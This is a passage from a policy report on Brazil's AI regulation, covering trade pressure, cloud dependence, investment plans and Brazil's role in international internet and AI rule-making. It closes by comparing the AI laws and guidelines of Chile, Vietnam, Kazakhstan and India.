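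One reason for the lack of effect is that the tariff left out many of Brazil's main exports to the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* lists coffee, beef, orange juice, aircraft and some energy products among the exclusions. Brazil's total exports grew 13.3% between January and November 2026, according to Pordeus León. That figure covers all destinations, so manufacturers that sell mainly to Americans may still have suffered losses, but the overall growth gave the government little economic reason to retreat.

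American businesses also disagree about using tariffs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports some of the findings and wants reforms, but it opposes new tariffs, which would raise costs for nearly 6,500 small American firms that import from Brazil. American regional airlines, which fly many Embraer jets, would have similar reasons to object to the aircraft tariff.

The effect of trade pressure on the AI bill is harder to judge. The Chamber missed its first deadlines in late 2025, when the investigation was already open, and tariffs were not among the reasons Motta gave for the delay in June 2026. The threat of tariffs may still have made deputies cautious in private. But American lobbyists and legislators attacked the digital markets bill more directly than the AI bill, yet only the digital markets bill passed. If tariffs were the main obstacle to regulation, the opposite result would have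 been more likely.

American demands on AI also conflict. IIPA (2026), an alliance of US copyright industries, asked that Brazil's AI proposals meet the intellectual property standards of the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of international AI commitments, while technology companies wanted fewer copyright duties. The Washington Examiner's *Brazil’s digital power grab punishes America and helps China* extends its "power grab" complaint about Brazil's competition bill to the AI bill.

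The aircraft tariff will be a harder test, because Embraer is one of Brazil's best-known manufacturers and can't easily replace American customers. The January hearing will probably come before the Senate votes on the digital markets bill, so senators may know whether the threat was serious. Brazil could also retaliate under a 2025 law that lets the government answer foreign trade measures with tariffs or by suspending intellectual property obligations. The November statement kept open the option of reciprocal measures.

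### Foreign clouds and foreign models

Tariffs affect Brazil's exports, but its weakness in AI is its dependence on imported computing services and technology. The Ministry of Finance estimated in 2025 that about 60% of the country's computing workload ran abroad. Even the government's cloud, run by the state companies Serpro and Dataprev, relies on technology from foreign suppliers.

The Brazilian company Maritaca AI built its first Portuguese language models in 2023 by further training existing ones, including Meta's LLaMA. This is a sensible way to get a good Portuguese model cheaply, but it means that a foreign company chose much of the original training data and could change the terms for the next version.

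A government that depends on foreign suppliers has to consider what happens if they leave. When Moraes blocked X, Brazilians lost a social network and many moved to others. If a dispute led a large cloud provider to withdraw, banks, hospitals and public agencies would have to move their systems, which could take months. No company has threatened to leave in this dispute, and one that did leave would lose a large market. Withdrawal is therefore unlikely, but the risk might still limit what regulators are willing to order.

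The government's main answer is the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, which it presented in July 2024 with a budget of about R$23 billion up to 2028.

| Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|
| AI in business | R$13.8 billion |
| Infrastructure and AI development | R$5.8 billion |
| Public services | R$1.8 billion |
| Training and skills | R$1.2 billion |
| Immediate projects | R$0.4 billion |
| Regulation and governance | R$0.1 billion |

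The infrastructure money is meant to pay for a supercomputer among the world's five most powerful and for language models trained on Brazilian data. This would help universities and small companies that cannot afford to rent enough computing power, but Brazil would still depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. The plan's infrastructure budget is also modest, at about two-fifths of the R$14.7 billion that Microsoft alone announced in September 2024 for cloud and AI investment in Brazil over three years.

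Regulation gets less than half of one percent of the plan's budget. That may be a poor allocation for a country that wants to supervise foreign models, because a few hundred million more reais would pay for many engineers at the ANPD and Cade but barely change the supply of chips.

The second policy is Redata, a tax break for data centres that Lula created by provisional measure in September 2025. It suspended federal taxes on computing equipment for companies that used clean energy and little water, put 2% of the equipment's value into Brazilian research, and generally reserved 10% of their computing capacity for the domestic market. Provisional measures lapse, so lasting incentives need an ordinary law.

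Under those conditions a data centre could sell up to 90% of its capacity to foreign customers. That may help exports and the power industry, but it would do less for a Brazilian hospital that needs cheap computing. It could also replace one dependence with another. The Washington Examiner reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, is preparing investments that would make Brazil a "pillar" of its Western Hemisphere operations, and presents this as a reason for Americans to worry.

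Locating a data centre in Brazil also doesn't guarantee Brazilian control over the data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order American providers to hand over data wherever they store it, so a US court may be able to order the disclosure of data held in São Paulo. Brazil's 2013 data localisation proposal would have had the same limitation.

Competition law may do more for customers than new data centers. Designation under the digital markets bill covers whole corporate groups, so Cade, the competition authority, could probably require a designated company to stop tying its AI assistant to its other software, or to make it easier and cheaper to move from its cloud to a competitor's. Brazilians would still depend on foreign technology, but less on any one supplier.

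Local data centres would still give Brazil leverage it now lacks over many AI companies, because those companies would then have assets in the country. Moraes could collect X's fines partly because Starlink had money in Brazilian accounts. A company with billions of reais of equipment in Ceará or São Paulo would find it much harder to ignore a Brazilian order, although a government that had just paid to attract the company might hesitate to issue one.

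## Brazil in international rule-making, from NETmundial to the UN talks on AI

Brazilian authorities can fine a foreign company or block its service within the country, but internationally Brazil has to persuade other governments. Since 2013 it has often tried to do so by hosting meetings and helping to write their final texts. Hosting a meeting does not mean that Brazil shaped the text, however, and even a text it did shape may have no effect.

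### NETmundial, April 2014

The first large meeting grew out of President Rousseff's anger at American surveillance. In September 2013 she told the UN General Assembly that Brazil would propose an international framework for governing the internet. In October she met Fadi Chehadé, head of ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, and then announced a world meeting in São Paulo (Fraundorfer 2017, *Brazil's Organization of the NETmundial Meeting*).

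Chehadé had his own reasons to help. The US government oversaw ICANN, and after Edward Snowden's disclosures the heads of the main technical organisations, including ICANN, called for that oversight to become more international.

Brazil also changed its position in an old dispute. According to Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, Brazil had traditionally wanted governments to lead internet governance, as Russia and China did. At home it worked differently. The government holds only nine of the 21 seats on the Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br. The committee helped organise the São Paulo meeting, known as NETmundial, on similar lines:

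1. Before the meeting, people and organisations from 46 countries sent in 188 contributions, which formed the basis of a draft.
2. On 23 and 24 April, governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers commented on the draft on equal terms, in São Paulo and from 30 remote hubs.
3. Small groups revised the wording while other participants watched.
4. A high-level committee settled the text on the last night and presented it to the closing session.

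NETmundial (2014) counted 1,480 participants from 97 countries, including those who joined remotely.

Jeremy Malcolm, a lawyer quoted in Ermert's *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”* (2014), thought industry lobbyists could still dictate wording in the small groups. But others could see them do it, unlike in trade negotiations at the time. Russia complained that the high-level committee had ultimately decided which proposals counted and had ignored Russia's idea of a UN mechanism. Although Russia lost the argument, it was right that the committee had the final say. The Ministry of Justice had kept the same power over the final draft when it consulted the public on the Marco Civil.

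Rousseff signed the Marco Civil on the first day of NETmundial, so comparing the law with the meeting's final statement is a fair test of how much of its own law Brazil could get into an international text.

| Subject | Marco Civil | NETmundial's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding in Brazil | "Non-binding", according to its preamble |
| Net neutrality | Operators must treat all traffic equally | On a list of points for later discussion |
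| Liability for users' posts | Generally only after a court order | Limits on liability should promote growth, innovation and the free flow of information |
| Surveillance | Authorities need a court order to read messages or see logs | Surveillance practices need a review against human rights law |

The net neutrality result disappointed the Brazilian hosts and civil society groups. The liability clause was stronger in the draft, which described protection for online services as "essential". The final version added a call for cooperation against illegal activity.

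The statement condemned mass surveillance in general terms but did not name the NSA. In NTIA's *Official Statement by the USG Delegation to NETmundial* (2014), the American delegation congratulated Brazil on its success. Russia, Cuba and India rejected the text. So did many civil society groups, which wrote in SFLC.in's *Civil Society Closing Statement At NETmundial 2014* (2014) that they were "disappointed" by what it left out.

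Two of the statement's requests were later met. It called for a longer mandate for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum that discusses policy but cannot decide it. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly renewed the forum for ten years instead of the previous five. The statement also called for an open process for ending American oversight of the internet's central registries of names and addresses. That oversight ended in October 2016, a year later than hoped.

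The United States announced its plan to give up the registries in March 2014, before the São Paulo meeting, so the meeting's final statement cannot have caused the decision. The approaching meeting may have hurried it, because American officials had a reason to arrive with a concession. Daniel Arnaudo and Roxana Radu, in a chapter of Souza, Viola and Lemos's *Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (2017), describe Brazil as a major part of the push for change. If they are right, Brazil gained more from calling the meeting than from the final statement.

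Brazil held a second meeting, NETmundial+10, in April 2024. More than 800 people attended, in person or online, and the organisers received 154 written contributions, according to a preliminary text from NETmundial+10 (2024). The meeting produced the São Paulo Guidelines on running consultations that include all the affected groups. CircleID (2024), a site for internet specialists, reported an apparently strong consensus on the value of this approach. Agreement was probably easier because the guidelines deal mainly with procedure, while the disputes that broke the consensus in 2014 were mostly about substance, such as surveillance and net neutrality.

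### Whether Italy copied the Marco Civil

Admirers of the Marco Civil usually cite Italy as proof of its influence abroad. In July 2015 a commission of Italy's Chamber of Deputies approved a Declaration of Internet Rights, whose 14 articles cover rights such as internet access, neutral treatment of data and anonymity.

Alessandro Molon, the Marco Civil's rapporteur, claimed in his preface to Souza, Viola and Lemos's *Understanding Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (2015) that the Italian commission was tasked with writing a bill based on the Brazilian experience. The programme for a conference at the Italian Chamber on 16 June 2014, *Verso una Costituzione per Internet* (2014), lists Molon as a speaker, which is evidence of contact six weeks before the commission started work. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist in Paris, told Chiusi for *Italy Pioneers An Internet Bill of Rights* (2014) that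 the Italian draft inherited several principles from the Marco Civil, including net neutrality.

Brazil has a smaller role in the Italians' own documents. A motion in the Italian Chamber of Deputies' *Testi allegati all'ordine del giorno* (2015) mentions the Marco Civil once, in a list of international initiatives. The declaration's preamble instead draws on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on personal data. Juan Carlos De Martin, a member of the commission, wrote to an international mailing list in March 2015 that its mandate was to survey existing charters, "starting with IRPC Charter, of course" (*Italy's draft Declaration of Internet Rights*). The Internet Rights and Principles Coalition (IRPC), an international network, wrote that charter.

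Kettemann (2015), in *Forza Internet Rights*, reports that De Martin called the IRPC charter the most important and mature of the earlier efforts. Kettemann had co-chaired the coalition, so he had as much reason as Molon to credit his own side for the result. But the Italian project's roots also predated the Marco Civil. Its chair, the jurist Stefano Rodotà, was already calling for a constitution for the internet in 2006, a year before Ronaldo Lemos proposed a civil law in Brazil.

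The wording also suggests that the Marco Civil had little influence on the Italian text. Both protect net neutrality, but that was a common demand by then. The Italian right to be forgotten follows a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Google. The strongest evidence is that the Italian text has no rule on when a platform becomes liable for a user's post, which was the Marco Civil's most distinctive clause.

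Italy may have taken more from Brazil's method of consulting the public. The commission put its draft online for five months and received 587 opinions, about half the number of comments on Brazil's draft bill in 2010. This link is uncertain too, because the Italian government had already consulted the public on internet principles in 2012.

Italy's declaration was a statement of principles and did not become law, unlike the Brazilian statute it drew on, which bound companies and judges. Rodotà described the declaration's value as cultural and political, according to WAN-IFRA (2015), the world association of news publishers. Ben Wagner, a researcher at a German university, had told Chiusi that another bill of rights was unlikely to change much.

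Claims of influence elsewhere are weaker still. Molon's preface also connects the Marco Civil with the American net neutrality rules of February 2015. Two years later, in the revised edition of the same book, Arnaudo and Radu found no direct connection between the Brazilian law and the American reform. The reform followed a long domestic dispute, in which about four million people sent comments to the US regulator. More recently, Latin American legislators drafting platform rules have borrowed visibly from the EU's Digital Services Act, although Brazil's law is older and comes from their own region.

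### AI at the G20 and BRICS

Brazil presided over the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2024. It chose AI and the "integrity of information" online as two of its digital themes while its Congress was arguing over both.

The leaders' declaration, adopted in Rio de Janeiro that November, listed human rights, transparency and human oversight among the issues AI policy must address, and recognised a role for the UN alongside other forums. But it also favoured a "pro-innovation" approach, which, like much of the AI passage, carried over from what the G20 had endorsed under India's presidency in 2023.

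Brazil left a clearer mark on the passage about platforms. In the declaration, which is not binding, the leaders called for platforms to be transparent and responsible, but only in line with the laws that already applied to them, so no government had to change anything. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, joined the declaration but recorded his objection to parts of it, including what he considered limits on free speech on social networks.

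In July 2025 Brazil hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia. President Lula argued there that AI must not become "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The leaders issued a separate statement on AI, which supported open-source development and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge (Cardoso, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, 2025). They wanted global governance of AI "with the United Nations at its core" (MLex, *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit*, 2025). Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries, not full members, also endorsed the statement.

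This was a large shift from NETmundial, which Brazil hosted in São Paulo in 2014. There, companies and activists helped draft the text, and Russia's request for a UN mechanism failed. In 2025 only governments signed, and their statement gave the UN the leading role. Russia and India, which had both rejected the NETmundial statement, accepted this one.

One explanation is that Brazil gave up some of its earlier approach to keep the coalition together. Another is that AI differs from the internet in who runs it. Engineers and non-profit bodies already ran much of the internet's core by 2014, so it made sense to include them in making rules for it. A few private companies build the most capable AI models, and a government with no such company at home may reasonably think it has the most influence at the UN.

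The BRICS statement's section on open-source AI has the most practical value for Brazil, where Maritaca AI built its first models on foreign ones. But the leaders did not commit any company to publishing a model. Chinese developers were already releasing open models for commercial reasons before the summit, and they could stop doing so.

### The UN bodies and the talks between the United States and China

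In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, and a global dialogue on AI for governments and other groups. The dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in 2026. The panel is meant to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. Neither body can give orders to governments or companies.

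The dates limit how much credit Brazil can claim. The BRICS leaders called for UN leadership only weeks before the Assembly's resolution, but governments had already promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that settled the details. Brazil helped show that a large group of countries wanted the UN involved, which may have made the resolution easier to adopt. The effect of such support is harder to trace than a change in wording.

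In late 2026 the United States and China held their own talks on AI, without countries like Brazil. Most of the companies that build the leading models are in the United States or China, so any limits the two governments agreed on would affect Brazilians, who had no say in them. Without such an agreement, a UN text supported by more than a hundred other countries still could not make either government restrain its companies.

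### What a host can change

Part of the case for hosting international talks is that the host can influence how rules are made. Fraundorfer argues that NETmundial revived debates about governing the internet democratically. The meeting also let people outside government see and influence an international text. A host can choose the subject, invite people whom others would leave out and set a date by which governments must take a position. Hosting costs little compared with building a supercomputer or fighting a trade war.

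Brazil achieved its best result through a coalition, without a summit. In late 2013, after the NSA had spied on both countries' leaders, Brazil and Germany sponsored a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. In 2015 they helped persuade the UN Human Rights Council to appoint an independent expert on privacy, who can investigate, report and criticise governments but cannot punish them. The post still exists, whereas the NETmundial statement created no lasting institution.

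The privacy campaign made a narrow request, with a partner from another region that shared Brazil's grievance. The G20 and BRICS texts on AI were much broader and asked for nothing that an observer could later check. Brazil could model an AI campaign on the privacy one, for example by asking developers to give every country's regulator the safety documents they already prepare for the EU. Developers could refuse, but a joint request from several large markets would be harder to ignore than one from Brazil alone.

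## Four other countries: Chile, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and India

Brazil's AI bill has been in Congress for more than three and a half years. The delay could come from Brazil's own politics, the openness of its lawmaking, or the difficulty of regulating AI in any country that mostly imports it. Comparing Brazil with four countries that took other approaches helps to separate these explanations. Chile consulted widely on a European-style bill, Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI statutes within months, and India published guidelines and kept using its existing laws.

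The four also differ in wealth. Kazakhstan is in the same income class as Brazil, and Vietnam was just below it on the World Bank's July 2025 list. Chile is richer, but is included because it is another South American country that makes laws in a similar way.

### Chile: one bill, two foreign models

Chile's government held two public consultations in 2020 and 2021 and published a national AI policy that did not propose a general AI law, leaving that for later. Danielle Zaror, a legal scholar at the University of Chile, describes the participation as broad but limited to qualified people, according to Gutiérrez and Hurtado's *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026).

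Legislators introduced Chile's first AI bill in April 2023. It would have set up a national commission and procedures for authorising AI systems, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Zaror thought the text had serious technical limits. When it began to advance anyway, President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its own bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies merged the two.

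The Chamber's committee heard from more than 35 companies, public bodies, academics and other groups in 2023 and 2024, three professors at the Catholic University of Chile report in *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025). The science ministry also ran three working groups, one each for legislators' advisers, experts and industry. The ministry's slides, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), mention no group for civil society.

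Chile's government amended its AI bill five times, and the text shrank from 32 permanent articles to 18 before it reached the Senate. One witness had criticised the role and membership of a technical advisory council, which the Chamber later removed from the bill. Other complaints had less effect, and the bill still gave Chile's new data protection agency broad powers over AI without clearly increasing its budget.

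Several provisions came from the EU AI Act:

- **Risk levels.** The bill has four, which CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) lists as unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk.
- **Bans.** It prohibits social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric identification in public places.
- **Definitions.** Amunátegui and colleagues found that the bill defined an "emotion recognition system" and then never used the term. The EU act needs that definition because it bans some such systems and regulates others. The drafters apparently copied the definition without the rules that depended on it.

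Zaror's objection to the liability clause shows how a general text can fit badly with local law. The clause applied the civil code's ordinary rules to all claims for damage. This overlapped with Chile's existing special rules for some cases, such as strict liability for traffic accidents.

President José Antonio Kast took office in March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). Experts warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, 2026). In September, the minister took a group that included legislators to Washington to discuss standards and governance (Corvalán, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*,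 2026).

The president's advisers, the ministry that manages relations with Congress and the finance ministry all objected to the new text, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over a tax break that would have let technology firms deduct the full cost of their investments at once.

In November the Senate committee stopped waiting and unanimously approved the old bill in principle. The government filed its replacement on 4 December. The new text requires no prior authorisation for AI, focuses on how the state uses it, and leaves sanctions to existing laws, according to Olmos and Rivera's *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (2026). Copyright and the tax incentives are left for later debate.

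The older text set a maximum fine of 20,000 UTM, a Chilean accounting unit. In early December 2026 that was worth about US$1.4 million, roughly a sixth of the R$50 million cap in Brazil's AI bill. If Chile's Congress accepts the replacement, the country's AI law will have no fines of its own.

Chile thus began following a different foreign model when it changed presidents. The minister's visit to Washington is evidence of contact but not of pressure, and she had announced the change of direction before she went. A government that can choose between Brussels, Washington and Singapore has more freedom than the term "rule-taker" implies, even if it writes little of the final text.

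The data protection agency also faces a delay. In October a Senate committee backed a bill to postpone the new data protection law by a year, to December 2027, and to enlarge the agency's board from three to five members (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). Boric's bill had relied on this agency to supervise AI. Brazil's ANPD, for all its limits, had been operating for almost six years by that October.

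Chile's narrower rules have already produced results. Its Transparency Council surveyed the algorithms that public bodies use and found that some allocated social benefits without people knowing or being able to claim them. People then gained ways to appeal and to get an explanation. Most retailers also complied with a 2022 consumer agency circular that told them to disclose chatbots and dynamic pricing. However, Zaror knew of no case in which labour inspectors had used their power under a 2022 law to examine the algorithms of delivery and ride-hailing platforms.

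### Vietnam: a statute in one autumn

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft AI law for comment in the autumn of 2025, and the National Assembly passed it on 10 December. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026), the law took effect in March 2026 and was the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia. Companies and experts could comment, but the ministry did not have to bargain with an opposition, because the Communist Party controls the Assembly.

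The English text in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026) makes it possible to compare individual definitions with European ones.

| Term | EU AI Act | Vietnam's law |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system with some autonomy that may adapt after deployment and infers outputs from its inputs | The same elements in nearly the same order |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Whoever uses a system under their control, except for personal, non-commercial purposes |
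| Serious incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | Also damage to cybersecurity or public order, and events that are only likely to cause damage |

The first row is weak evidence of European influence, because the EU took its definition largely from the OECD and Vietnam could have done the same. The second is stronger evidence, because the OECD's definition of an AI system doesn't cover deployers. Vietnam's own addition in the third row could let the authorities treat a chatbot's answers about politics as an incident that threatens public order, which European regulators could not easily do.

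The law also separates the "developer", which controls a model's training data or parameters, from the "provider", which sells a system under its own name. The EU act calls both providers. If a Hanoi company sells a customer-service chatbot built on an American model, it is the provider under Vietnamese law and the American company is the developer. The distinction is useful in a country where many firms build on foreign models, as Maritaca AI did in Brazil.

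Other chapters of Vietnam's AI law have little to do with Europe. Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026) describes measures on infrastructure, technological sovereignty, training and support for businesses. Brazil put most of its equivalent measures in a separate investment plan.

So far the government has mostly written the rules that the statute left open. It published a list of 46 high-risk systems in July 2026, four months after the law took effect (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). Until then, companies had to guess whether the strictest duties applied to them. By October, Vietnamese generative AI systems that met certain conditions could enter a test scheme with legal protection, according to *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (Viet Nam News, 2026). Systems already in use before March 2026 generally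 have a year to comply, and those in health, education and finance have 18 months, so the law will not fully apply until September 2027.

### Kazakhstan: European bans with exceptions

Members of the Majilis, the lower house of Kazakhstan's parliament, sponsored an AI bill that passed its first reading in May 2025. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November, and it took effect in January 2026. Politics in Kazakhstan centres on the president, who had made AI a national priority and created a ministry for it in September 2025. The bill therefore faced little organised opposition.

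The law's list of banned systems closely follows the EU's. It covers manipulation that distorts people's behaviour, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification in public places. But the law allows such identification where other laws permit it, so parliament can widen the exception by amending a policing statute. The EU act, by contrast, lists the permitted purposes itself.

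Kazakhstan's copyright rule also comes from Europe. Developers may train models on protected works unless the rights holder has forbidden it in a form that software can read. Brazil's AI bill would also let authors refuse, but it would make developers pay for the works they use. Kazakhstan's rule is cheaper for developers and easier to administer, but it gives nothing to authors who don't know they can opt out.

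Enforcement depends largely on the new AI ministry, whose main task is to promote the technology. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-risk systems, but the fines are too small to deter a foreign platform. A large company's first fine is on the order of US$1,000. Suspension of a system would be a more serious threat. The law has been in force for less than eleven months, so there has been little time to enforce it.

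### India: guidelines on top of existing law

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft report drew more than 2,500 public submissions. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, since existing laws covered many of the risks.

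India's guidelines are voluntary. The committee adapted their seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", from a report for India's central bank rather than a foreign text. The guidelines also propose a group of officials to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise that group and a larger role for the country's AI Safety Institute.

In October 2025 the ministry proposed separate, binding rules requiring platforms to label AI-generated images and video, with the label covering at least a tenth of the picture. Companies objected that this was unworkable, and the final rules of February 2026 required a prominent label without fixing its size. The same rules cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. That limit was not in the October draft, so those most affected had no chance to comment on it.

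India also acted on sexualised images made with Grok. On 2 January 2026, the ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done to stop them. X then blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. India's demand came more than two weeks before Brazil's ANPD and its partners sent X their first recommendation. Neither country used an AI law. The ANPD relied on data protection law, while India threatened to remove X's legal protection from liability for users' posts.

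Relying on existing law leaves people with less protection when that law is not yet fully in force. India passed its data protection act in 2023, but the rules that put it into practice came out only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties. A loan applicant in India rejected by a lender's software in 2026 therefore had fewer usable rights than one in Brazil, who could at least ask for a review under the LGPD.

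In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed that AI developers should have an automatic licence to train on any work they had lawfully obtained, and pay royalties through a collecting body. This is close to the payment in Brazil's AI bill, except that Indian authors could not refuse to let their work be used. India may have reached the idea independently, since both countries have large music and film industries and many creators who cannot negotiate with a foreign company.

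### The five countries compared

| | Brazil | Chile | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income class | Upper-middle | High | Lower-middle in July 2025 | Upper-middle | Lower-middle |
| Population | 213 million | About 20 million | About 100 million | About 20 million | More than 1.4 billion |
| Main text | Bill | Bill | Statute | Statute | Guidelines |
| First drafters | Jurists named by the Senate | Legislators, then the government | Science ministry | Legislators | Expert committee |
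| Outside comment | Hearings | Hearings, working groups | Short public comment | Limited | Open written comments |
| Main foreign source | EU, heavily adapted | EU, then US and Singapore | EU and OECD | EU | None for the principles |
| Enforcer | ANPD and sector regulators, if passed | Existing regulators, under the new text | Government ministries | AI ministry | Existing regulators |
| Position in December 2026 | Before the Chamber | Before the Senate | In force, with grace periods | In force | In use, not binding |

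There is little sign that Brazil influenced any of the four countries. Chile's ministry cites European rules and UNESCO and OECD principles as sources in its slides. Amunátegui and colleagues list precedents from China, the United States, the EU, Japan and California, but none from Brazil, although its Senate had passed the AI bill a year earlier. The bill was still unfinished, which is a good reason not to copy it.

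### Whether consultation costs time

The countries that legislated fastest consulted the least. Vietnam took about three months to go from published draft to statute, and Kazakhstan took six months from first reading to signature. Chile's bill is in its third year and Brazil's in its fourth.

But consultation didn't cause most of the delay in the slow countries. Chile finished its main hearings in 2024, and its Chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. Chile then lost a year because a new government decided to replace the text and took months to agree on its own version. In Brazil, the Chamber's hearings ended in September 2025, and meeting the deadlines it missed in 2026 depended on the rapporteur and party leaders.

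India is the best evidence that an open process can be quick. It went from a draft report to final guidelines in about ten months, with thousands of submissions in between, and finished its binding rules on labels in less than four months. Guidelines are easier to agree on than a statute because nobody can be fined under them, so the labelling rules are the fairer comparison, though a ministry made them without a vote in parliament.

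In the slow cases, opponents could stop the bill. A Chilean president can lose an election, and a Brazilian rapporteur can refuse to publish a report. Vietnam's ministry faced no similar obstacle. A country can add a few months of public comment with little downside, but it can't match Vietnam's speed without giving up the political competition that gives the government a reason to listen to those comments.

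### Whether quick laws are enforced

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have statutes in force but are still early in applying them. Peru, which Gutiérrez and Hurtado studied alongside Chile, has had its law for longer. In July 2023 it became the first country in Latin America with a law dedicated to AI, a short text of principles with no concrete duties.

1. The implementing regulation came only in September 2025, more than two years later.
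2. It took effect in January 2026, with deadlines for particular duties spread over the period to September 2030.
3. Impact assessments for high-risk systems are compulsory for public bodies but voluntary for companies.
4. The lead authority, an office under the prime minister, cannot inspect or punish companies.

Gianfranco Mejía, a Peruvian academic who took part in the study's seminar, expects companies to argue that the regulation goes beyond what the law authorised. If a court agrees, Peru will lose the time it saved in Congress. Vietnam's statute is less exposed to this objection because it is much more detailed than Peru's.

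Brazil and India, neither of which has an AI statute, have a clearer record of action against AI products than the countries that passed one quickly. In the first years, a working regulator with powers over data or platforms seems to matter more than an AI statute. Such statutes can still be useful, since neither Brazil's data law nor India's platform rules require a company to test a hiring program before using it.

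### Market size and procedure

India and Brazil are also the two largest markets in the group, so their success with X may be due to their size. X has far more to lose in India than in Chile, and a small country's threat of a ban is easier to ignore. Chile's older bill was also weak against foreign companies. As CNN Chile describes it, the bill covered those domiciled in Chile, which might leave out a developer that serves Chileans from abroad.

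Malaysia, with about 34 million people and no AI statute, is a counterexample. It blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access later that month after X added safeguards. But several governments were pressing X at once, so Malaysia may have benefited from the others' pressure.

Governments of countries with large markets can also back down under industry pressure. In March 2024 India's IT ministry told platforms to get permission before offering AI models that were still unreliable or under test. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks.

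A country's size seems to affect whether foreign companies obey its rules, and the way it makes those rules affects what they require. India's labelling requirement became workable because companies could comment on the draft. They could not comment on the three-hour removal rule, which gives them the same incentive to delete too much that worried Marcel Leonardi in the Marco Civil consultation.

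### General laws and narrow ones

Gutiérrez and Hurtado also offer the widest count of AI regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean. As of 3 July 2026, their database contained 716 laws, bills and other legal instruments from 23 countries and territories. More than 80% date from 2023 or later. Brazil has the most, with 212, followed by Mexico with 126.

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
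| In progress | 423 | 59.1% |
| Shelved | 165 | 23.0% |
| Approved | 113 | 15.8% |

Only 109 of the 716 are general AI laws or proposals for them. Another 268 deal with AI in one field, such as criminal or labour law. Gutiérrez and Hurtado argue that such targeted reforms pass and take effect more easily. Peru and Colombia have made the use of AI an aggravating factor in certain crimes. In Chile, a bill on deepfakes won 128 votes on its general principles in July 2026, while the framework bill was stalled (Cooperativa, *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA*, 2026). Brazil's law on children's online safety fits the same pattern.

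The pattern is plausible, but the study supports it with examples and does not compare approval rates for general and narrow bills. How easily a bill passes is also a poor measure of its value. Legislators can easily vote for longer prison sentences for fraud committed with AI, but these do nothing for a person whose loan application a program rejected.

Amunátegui and colleagues make the strongest case for the narrow approach. They compare a framework law for AI to one for electricity, because the danger depends on the use. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They would amend each sector's laws and let its regulator apply the changes. This approach misses uses that no regulator covers, and they partly accept this by proposing universal technical standards for building models.

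Gutiérrez and Hurtado also warn against "institutional mimicry", or copying a foreign law without the institutions that make it work. Chile's unused definition is a small example, and an AI supervisor that is not yet running is a larger one. But sharing a foreign text also has benefits, since a developer that has already classified its system for Europe can reuse much of that work in Vietnam or Kazakhstan.

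### How far five cases can go

The two countries that legislated quickly are also the only two without competitive elections, and the two that acted most visibly against an AI company are the largest. A comparison of five countries cannot separate the effects of political system and size. Schwab and colleagues' survey covers twenty jurisdictions, but it records what legal texts require, not whether anyone obeys them.

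The other limit is that none of the new statutes has been in force for a full year, and Chile's government replaced its text only in December 2026. The first good test of a fast law will come in Vietnam after March 2027, when the grace period for most existing systems ends and the government has to decide what to do about companies that have not complied.
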